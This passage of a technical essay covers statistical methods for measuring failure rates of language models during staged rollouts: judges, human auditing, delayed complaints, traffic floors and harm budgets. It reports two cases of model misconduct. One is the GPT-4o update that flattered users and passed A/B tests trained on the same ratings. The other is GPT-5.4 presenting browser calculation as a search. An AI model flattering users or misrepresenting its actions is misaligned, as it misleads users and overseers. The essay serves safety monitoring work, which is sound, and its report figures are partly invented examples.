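Suppose reviewers can check 10,000 of a million conversations. They review all 1,090 that the judge flagged and a random 8,910 of the others. About 90 of the reviewed conversations contain a failure, so the raw rate is 90 per 10,000, ninety times the true rate. Choosing which conversations to review has biased the estimate, just as choosing where to send traffic can.

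The remedy is also the same. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide each human label by the probability that its conversation went to a reviewer. This probability may depend on the judge's output and all earlier labels, but not on the label the reviewer is about to give. It must also stay above a fixed floor. In a rollout, the developer needs the probabilities of both assignment and review. If the candidate has a 1% share and reviewers read 10% of its unflagged conversations, each failure they find there counts as 1,000 in the estimate for all traffic.

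Gao and colleagues recommend setting the review probability in proportion to the human label's uncertainty, measured by its standard deviation given the judge's output. In the example, reviewers should be 87 times as likely to read a flagged conversation as an unflagged one. The method produces a confidence sequence, so reviewers can stop once the interval is narrow enough. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

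The savings in a safety rollout would depend on the failures the judge misses. Reviewing the flagged conversations and 8,910 others gives a standard error of 0.35 per 10,000, compared with 1.0 for a purely random sample of the same size. But only about 10 of the million conversations contain an unflagged failure, and the reviewers have a 91% chance of finding none of them. If they find one, it counts as 112 failures and more than doubles the estimate. The normal approximation does not work here. If the reviewers find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.4 missed failures per 10,000. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more failures but also produce more false alarms to review.

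An unrecorded change in reviewing can make a version look less safe than it is. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of each version's flags, then start checking a fifth of the candidate's after its first confirmed failure. The candidate's confirmed failures per conversation will double from then on, although it is no less safe. The analyst can correct for this only if someone recorded the change.

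Evaluators can also choose test prompts adaptively. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly run whichever prompt they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. This cut the number of runs by over 40% on two agent benchmarks but helped little on a set of harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt. They also note that if a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, the estimate describes the model and judge together.

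### Failures that arrive late

Complaints may take days to arrive, and human reviews can take longer. Suppose each stage of the running example lasts a week and the developer learns of failures only through complaints, half of which arrive in the week of the conversation and half in the week after. At the end of the ramp, the developer has counted 36 of the candidate's 61 failures and 214 of the incumbent's 239. The candidate's rate appears to be 0.59 per 10,000 and the incumbent's 0.90, because most of the candidate's conversations are recent. The candidate looks 34% safer, although the two are equally safe.

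The gates also act on incomplete counts, because some complaints arrive late. A candidate with five times the incumbent's failure rate should have about five failures in stage 1, so a gate that stops the rollout at three failures would stop it 88% of the time. If half the complaints have yet to arrive, the gate stops it only 46% of the time. Comparing the versions within a stage keeps the ratio of their failure rates correct if delays are the same for both, but it understates the difference between the rates, and the evidence is weaker because fewer failures have been counted.

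A simple fix is a *matched follow-up window*. The developer counts only failures found within, say, 14 days of the conversation, and excludes conversations less than 14 days old. Every conversation then has the same time to produce a complaint. A shorter window allows earlier decisions but counts only failures that are found quickly. The developer can apply the window only if each complaint identifies the conversation it concerns.

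The window does not help if one version's failures take longer to surface. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) studies bandits in which good and bad outcomes arrive at different speeds, or never arrive. An average of the outcomes received so far can then be badly wrong. In one example, a version succeeds half the time but only its failures are ever reported, so its observed success rate is zero. In a rollout, failures are more likely than successes to go unreported.

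Han's main algorithm temporarily gives missing outcomes the best possible value, so it keeps trying versions whose results are still pending. This helps it find the best version, but a safety gate should be more cautious and hold the candidate's share of traffic until the window has closed. Han also proved that no allocation rule can reliably find the better version if the versions differ only in outcomes that nobody reports.

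### Failures that nobody counts

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a failure can go uncounted. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. The update did well in A/B tests, and according to OpenAI, its offline evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results and launched the update.

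OpenAI had also trained the update on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the A/B tests relied on, and it acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The tests were therefore partly checking whether the model had learned to get the ratings it was trained to get. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as quoted by Willison (2025), says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions develop over time.

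A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have revealed the sycophancy. If a signal is unrelated to a failure, $J$ is zero and the correction divides by zero. If users are less likely to complain about a flattering answer than an honest one, $J$ is negative, and a model's failure rate will appear to fall as it flatters more.

OpenAI later began to measure sycophancy directly. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model, it checked a random sample of responses and found that, compared with the latest GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

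Developers can also ask people to read random conversations without a checklist. This might well reveal a habit as common as GPT-4o's flattery, but finding no problems in 300 conversations only rules out problems that occur in more than 1% of conversations, with 95% confidence.

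## How should a rollout be designed and reported?

Measuring a failure rate on live traffic means letting some failures happen. Cutting a suspect version's traffic protects users but leaves the developer with less data. A *floor* is a minimum share of traffic that a version keeps whatever the results. It keeps the data coming, and the developer can work out beforehand how much risk it adds for users.

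### What a floor costs

With a 5% floor, the candidate handles at least 50,000 conversations in a stage of a million. If it fails in 3 of every 10,000 conversations and the incumbent in 1, the floor causes about 10 extra failures per stage. The table compares three floors for this candidate. The last column gives the chance that the exact comparison of failures within a single stage, run as a one-sided 5% test, detects the difference.

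| Floor | Candidate conversations | Extra failures per stage | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 35% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 20 | 99% |

Raising the candidate's share of traffic from 1% to 5% adds eight failures and makes detection likely rather than unlikely. Raising it to 10% adds another ten failures and improves detection only a little. At small shares, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many conversations the candidate has handled. Five stages at 1% therefore cause the same ten extra failures as one stage at 5% and provide about as much evidence, but take five times as long.

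If the alarm was false and the candidate is as safe as the incumbent, the floor causes no extra failures. A developer who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should expect five extra failures per stage. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies and the alternative is to discard a good model because of bad luck.

A traffic floor is not defensible when a single failure could do severe and irreversible harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or when more data could not change the decision, for instance because the developer will retrain the model anyway. Dropping the floor limits the choice of methods, because BOLS and inverse probability weighting need every version to keep some traffic. Confidence sequences and exact intervals for planned totals remain valid even after a version's share falls to zero.

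### Ramps with a budget for harm

A developer can also limit the total harm and derive the traffic shares from that limit. Li and colleagues start with a budget and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, which they call the risk of ruin. In a safety rollout, the budget $B$ would be a limit on extra failures, which are the candidate's failures minus those the incumbent would have had in the same conversations. The developer can't observe how the incumbent would have done in those conversations, so the algorithm estimates its failures from the incumbent's own traffic.

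The algorithm divides $\delta$ into a tolerance $\Delta_t$ for each stage, such that $1-\prod_t(1-\Delta_t)\le\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$ and three equal tolerances, each is 1.7%. Suppose the candidate has had $x$ failures in $M$ conversations so far, and the current estimates of the two failure rates are $\hat p_1$ for the candidate and $\hat p_0$ for the incumbent. If the candidate gets $m$ conversations in the next stage, the predicted total of extra failures is

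$$\mu(m)=x+\hat p_1m-\hat p_0(M+m).$$

The variance of this prediction is

$$s^2(m)=m\,v_1+m^2u_1+(M+m)\,v_0+(M+m)^2u_0,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the variances of single outcomes, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ express the remaining uncertainty about the two rates. The algorithm chooses the largest $m$ that satisfies

$$\mu(m)+z_t\,s(m)\le B,$$

where a standard normal variable exceeds $z_t$ with probability $\Delta_t$. Squaring turns this into a quadratic equation, so the next share takes no simulation to find. The candidate never gets more than half the traffic. A developer can also hold back part of the budget for later stages, which in the paper's simulations led to faster ramps when a release began badly and then improved.

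In the running example, with a budget of 20 extra failures and no prior information about either rate, the formula allows a candidate with one failure in stage 1 about 84,000 conversations in stage 2, or 8.4% of traffic. After four failures, it allows about 20,000. But if the candidate has no failures, its estimated failure rate and variance are both zero, and its share jumps to 50%. A candidate that fails in 3 of every 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of getting through stage 1 without a failure. It would then cause about 100 extra failures in stage 2, five times the budget, so this case alone uses up the whole 5% tolerance.

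The problem is that the algorithm models outcomes as normally distributed. Li and colleagues tested it in 5,000 simulated rollouts of ten stages with 500 users each. Even with yes-or-no outcomes, the risk of ruin was about 1.2%, below the tolerance of 5%, but the success rates in that test were 58% and 42%. When the release got worse from stage to stage, the algorithm failed to control the risk because it predicted each stage from earlier ones. The method also assumes no interference, meaning that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version another user gets.

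For rare failures, the developer needs a cautious prior, a limit on how fast the new version's share of traffic can grow, or both. Li and colleagues extend the method to other outcome models, using simulation and an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. With a tolerance of 1.7%, the inequality requires the predicted cost to stay 7.6 standard deviations below the budget, compared with 2.1 under the normal model.

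The harm budget should set each version's share of traffic, and a separate method should produce the confidence interval, because staying within the budget doesn't make an interval valid. A developer could satisfy the budget by giving the candidate no traffic, but would then have no estimate of its failure rate. The algorithm that sets the shares also biases the raw failure rate by adapting them to earlier results, and its own uncertainty estimates depend on the prior and aren't guaranteed to have 95% coverage.

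### Comparing ramp rules

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) compares three rules for rollouts at Uber. All three run alongside a sequential test that checks for harm every hour and can trigger a rollback.

The *time-based* ramp increases the traffic share on a preset schedule unless the test raises an alarm. The *power-based* ramp calculates how many users the test needs to detect a difference of a chosen size. If the observed difference is larger, fewer users are enough, so the next stage grows less. The *risk-based* ramp, which resembles Li and colleagues' rule, allows the largest sample that keeps the probability of losing more than a set amount below a limit, here 10%.

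Zhao and colleagues ran each rule 200 times on real session data, both without a fault and with an artificial one that changed the metric by about 5%:

| Ramp | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release without a fault | Faulty runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
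| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based ramp was fastest by both measures and came close to its 10% target. The power-based ramp had the lowest average loss. The metric had a mean of 0.7, so none of these times apply to rare failures. The risk-based rule's printed formula for the next share needs checking before use because it appears to have its minimum and maximum swapped. As printed, it never gives less than 50%, although the text describes 50% as the maximum.

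Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with the time-based ramp because it is simple and gives engineers more control. If the developer halts only between stages, this ramp also makes the final interval easier to calculate, because the candidate can end with only a few possible totals. A risk-based ramp can end with almost any total, so the developer needs a confidence sequence or a separate analysis of each stage.

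### Designs that make the analysis easier

Uber's template gives the candidate and a control group equal shares in every stage up to 50% and leaves all other users out of the analysis. Both groups then have the same mix of early and late traffic, so drift can't create a false difference in their pooled rates. In the running example, this would exclude 1.78 million incumbent conversations and increase the half-width for the margin from 2.8 to 3.5 per 100,000. The stage-by-stage methods handle drift without discarding data, so equal groups are mainly useful when a dashboard can show only pooled rates.

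Another option is a small randomised group whose shares never change. The developer might reserve 2% of all traffic, split it evenly between the two versions throughout the rollout, and apply the gates only to the other 98%. Since results never affect the size of this group, an ordinary fixed-sample interval is valid for it. The group must keep running even after a gate halts the rest of the rollout, so it is a floor on each version's traffic and exposes users to the same harm as any other floor.

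Such a group measures the rates of common failures precisely, but not those of rare ones. After three stages, its 30,000 candidate conversations would measure a 5% rate of sycophancy to within 0.25 percentage points. At a failure rate of 10 per 100,000, they would contain about three failures, and the exact interval for three failures would run from 2 to 29 per 100,000.

*An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) uses all the traffic instead. Its Mixture Adaptive Design blends the bandit's assignment probabilities with those of a fixed random split. If an even split between two versions gets 10% of the weight, a version the bandit would drop still receives 5% of traffic. The paper proves that the resulting confidence sequence for the margin is valid in large samples and keeps narrowing under nearly any bandit algorithm, including ones that update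 in batches.

Software should log each conversation's assignment probability when it makes the assignment, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that probability later. With that log, the same weighted estimates work for many designs. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* covers bandits, assignment that balances the groups' characteristics, and designs that redraw the random split repeatedly.

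The developer should also fix the number of stages and the gates in advance. Airbnb's automated ramp, for example, flags a metric that falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.01 in the first 24 hours. A gate designed for common events can be too weak to detect increases in rare ones. With the same p-value limit in stage 1 of the running example, the gate would need at least five candidate failures among 100 to flag a problem, and a candidate with three times the incumbent's failure rate would reach that number only 18% of the time.

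A responsible developer will keep the option of an emergency stop. Stopping at a fixed, high number of failures need not invalidate an exact interval. If the rule ends stage 3 at 100 candidate failures, a stage that finishes with 52 never triggered the stop, and the probability of finishing with 52 or fewer is the same with or without the rule. Stopping because someone feels uneasy has no such guarantee and calls for a confidence sequence.

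### When the reported version was chosen for its results

A developer may test several candidates and publish results only for the best one. Suppose five candidates each have a true failure rate of 10 per 100,000 and each handle 100,000 conversations. The candidate with the fewest failures will have 6.5 on average. Its ordinary exact 95% upper limit will fall below the true rate 14% of the time, compared with 3% for a candidate chosen before the test.

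*Simultaneous* intervals solve this by being correct for all five candidates at once. Dividing the 5% error equally among the candidates gives each a 99% upper limit. The limit for the best candidate is then too low only 1.4% of the time, however the developer chose it. If that candidate had six failures, its upper limit would rise from 11.8 to 14.6 per 100,000.

The alternative is a *conditional* interval, such as one computed from the last stage alone, provided the developer chooses the version before that stage. Chen and Andrews show that a more precise interval is possible if the developer followed a fully specified rule that can be written as a set of linear inequalities, such as epsilon-greedy allocation followed by reporting the best version. The gain is smaller with Thompson sampling, because one can infer almost everything about the earlier differences between versions from its traffic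 shares. For a ramp that ends at 50%, the last stage is usually enough. In the running example, that stage would have about 50 candidate failures, giving an exact interval of 7.4 to 13.2 per 100,000.

The same problem arises with categories of failure. If a developer tracks 20 behaviours and highlights the one that improved most, the improvement is probably exaggerated. Google recommends perhaps no more than a dozen metrics for a canary, which also limits this problem.

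Williams and colleagues handled several categories at once when they searched GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled items. They allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times in the sample, for an overall risk of error of 5%. They could then rule out new kinds more common than 2.9 per 100,000 at that level of risk, provided the audit was as sensitive as they assumed.

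### An estimate that no traffic rule affects

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to estimate a candidate's failure rate without showing its answers to users. The method takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model. For each message, the candidate receives the conversation up to that point and writes a new answer to replace the older model's. Graders then count the failures. Because the candidate answers every prompt in the sample, its results can't affect how much data it gets.

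OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and on 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, about half of forecasts would fall between 6.7 and 15. That compares well with stage 1 of the running example, where one failure in 10,000 conversations gives an exact interval from 0.3 to 56 per 100,000. By the end of the ramp, the live interval is narrower, and it has a coverage guarantee that the simulation lacks.

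The largest errors were about ten times the median. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The live rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

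For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change. Across all 20 behaviours, they had no overall advantage.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the method can't replace targeted tests for catastrophic failures. It also simulates only one answer at a time and can't show how users will adapt to the new model. It is most useful in a rollout before stage 1, when the developer needs a starting share, a prior for the harm budget and thresholds for the gates.

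### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ramp, one analysis at the end | Exact interval for the candidate; stage-by-stage comparison for the margin | Shares written down before release |
| Halts only at the end of a stage | Exact intervals for every possible total | A complete list of totals |
| Halts at any moment | Gamma mixture | Decisions based only on past results |
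| Fixed number of stages, dozens of failures per version in each | BOLS with coefficients for the planned ramp | Some traffic for both versions throughout |
| Few failures per stage | Binomial comparison in each stage, combined by Fisher's rule | A constant ratio between the failure rates |
| Usage changes, and the target is all traffic | Plain IPW | Logged probabilities and enough failures at the smallest share |
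| Shares depend on the prompt | IPW-Z or a confidence sequence for weighted scores | A logged probability for every conversation |
| Publication only after promotion, or only for the best version | Last stage alone | A decision to end the rollout made before that stage |
| Failures too severe for a floor | Deployment simulation and targeted tests | Prompts similar to future use |

When two rows apply, the method has to meet both requirements.

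### What developers publish

Williams and colleagues report live failure rates for four successive models. Hateful content, for instance, occurred in 11.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the measurement window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release, so early results could not affect when counting stopped. Their error bars show one standard error, assuming independent outcomes, which corresponds to about 68% coverage. The models served in different periods, so differences between their rates may also reflect changes in usage.

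OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent production traffic. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of failures observed. With equal traffic, a fall from 100 failures to 35 would give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 76% for the reduction, while a fall from 20 to 7 would give an interval of 17% to 85%. A limited search of OpenAI's publications only found no live failure rate with an interval that accounts for adaptive traffic shares.

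A trustworthy rollout report should state:

- the definition of a failure, how people or judges counted failures, and the judge's error rates for each version;
- everything that differs between the versions, including system prompts, settings and fallbacks;
- which users and conversations were eligible, and whether software randomised users or conversations;
- the dates, shares, conversations and failures for each version in every stage;
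- the rule for every gate and emergency stop, and any occasion when somebody overrode it;
- the date of the analysis plan and every later change to it;
- the target of each interval, the method, and whether its coverage holds over all rollouts or only among promoted versions;
- how many candidates and failure categories the developer examined;
- how many users account for the failures.

Stage-by-stage counts matter most because readers can use them to recheck the results using a different method. Changes to the plan also matter because they can alter the conclusion. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, revised them before seeing the live results, and corrected errors afterwards. The p-value for their comparison with forecasts based on OpenAI's older test prompts was 0.13 at first, then 0.006, and finally 0.047. The team published all three values and warned against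 treating the last as confirmation.

### A specimen report

Here is what a report on the running example might look like, with invented counts:

> Versions A and B, which differ only in the model, ran side by side in the consumer chat product for three one-week stages of 1,000,000 conversations each. Software assigned each conversation at random, and no conversation switched versions. A failure is an answer that helps a user plan violence. An automated judge read every conversation, and reviewers checked all its flags before the next stage began. In tests on 200 known failures from each version, the judge caught 181 of A's and 178 of B's, so the true rates are probably about 11% higher than the confirmed rates reported here. B received 1% of conversations in stage 1, 10% in stage 2 and 50% in stage 3. It had 2 failures in 10,000 conversations, then 12 in 100,000 and 52 in 500,000, while A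 had 101 in 990,000, then 83 in 900,000 and 50 in 500,000. The plan, written before stage 1, set these shares and made stage 3 the last. It required a halt if B had four or more failures in stage 1 or 18 or more in stage 2, and an emergency stop at 100 in stage 3. At A's usual rate of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, these gates would halt an equally safe version before stage 3 about 3% of the time, and one that fails three times as often more than 99% of the time. Nobody overrode a gate or changed the plan. In stage 3, B failed in 10.4 of every 100,000 conversations (95% interval 7.8 to 13.6), which was 0.4 more than A (95% interval −3.6 to 4.4). Both intervals use stage 3 alone, so their coverage holds among versions that reach it. B met the plan's requirement that the upper limit for the difference be below 5, but the data are still compatible with B failing anywhere from 31% less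 often to 56% more often than A. B's 52 failures in stage 3 came from 50 users, and allowing for the repeats would widen the interval for its rate by about 4%. Over all stages, B had 66 failures in 610,000 conversations, or 10.8 per 100,000 (95% interval 7.9 to 14.5). This interval allows for all three points at which the rollout could have ended, and its coverage holds over all rollouts, including halted ones. It assumes that B's failure rate was constant; A's rates of 10.2, 9.2 and 10.0 in the three stages show no clear drift. B was the only candidate. Violence is one of six failure categories, and the 95% coverage applies to each category separately. During the rollout, B caused an estimated 6 more failures than A would have in the same conversations, give or take 21. These results do not cover business customers, who did not take part, or attacks that people develop after full release.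 A will keep a random 5% of traffic for four more weeks to continue the comparison.

The interval from stage 3 alone is narrower than the one from all three stages, even though it uses less data, because it doesn't have to account for the possibility that the rollout could have ended earlier.

If B had produced four failures in stage 1, the developer would have halted its rollout under the same plan and reported a failure rate of 40 per 100,000, with an interval from 8 to 119. Halting would still have been a reasonable precaution, but the developer could not have concluded from that interval that B was less safe, because it includes A's rate of about 10.
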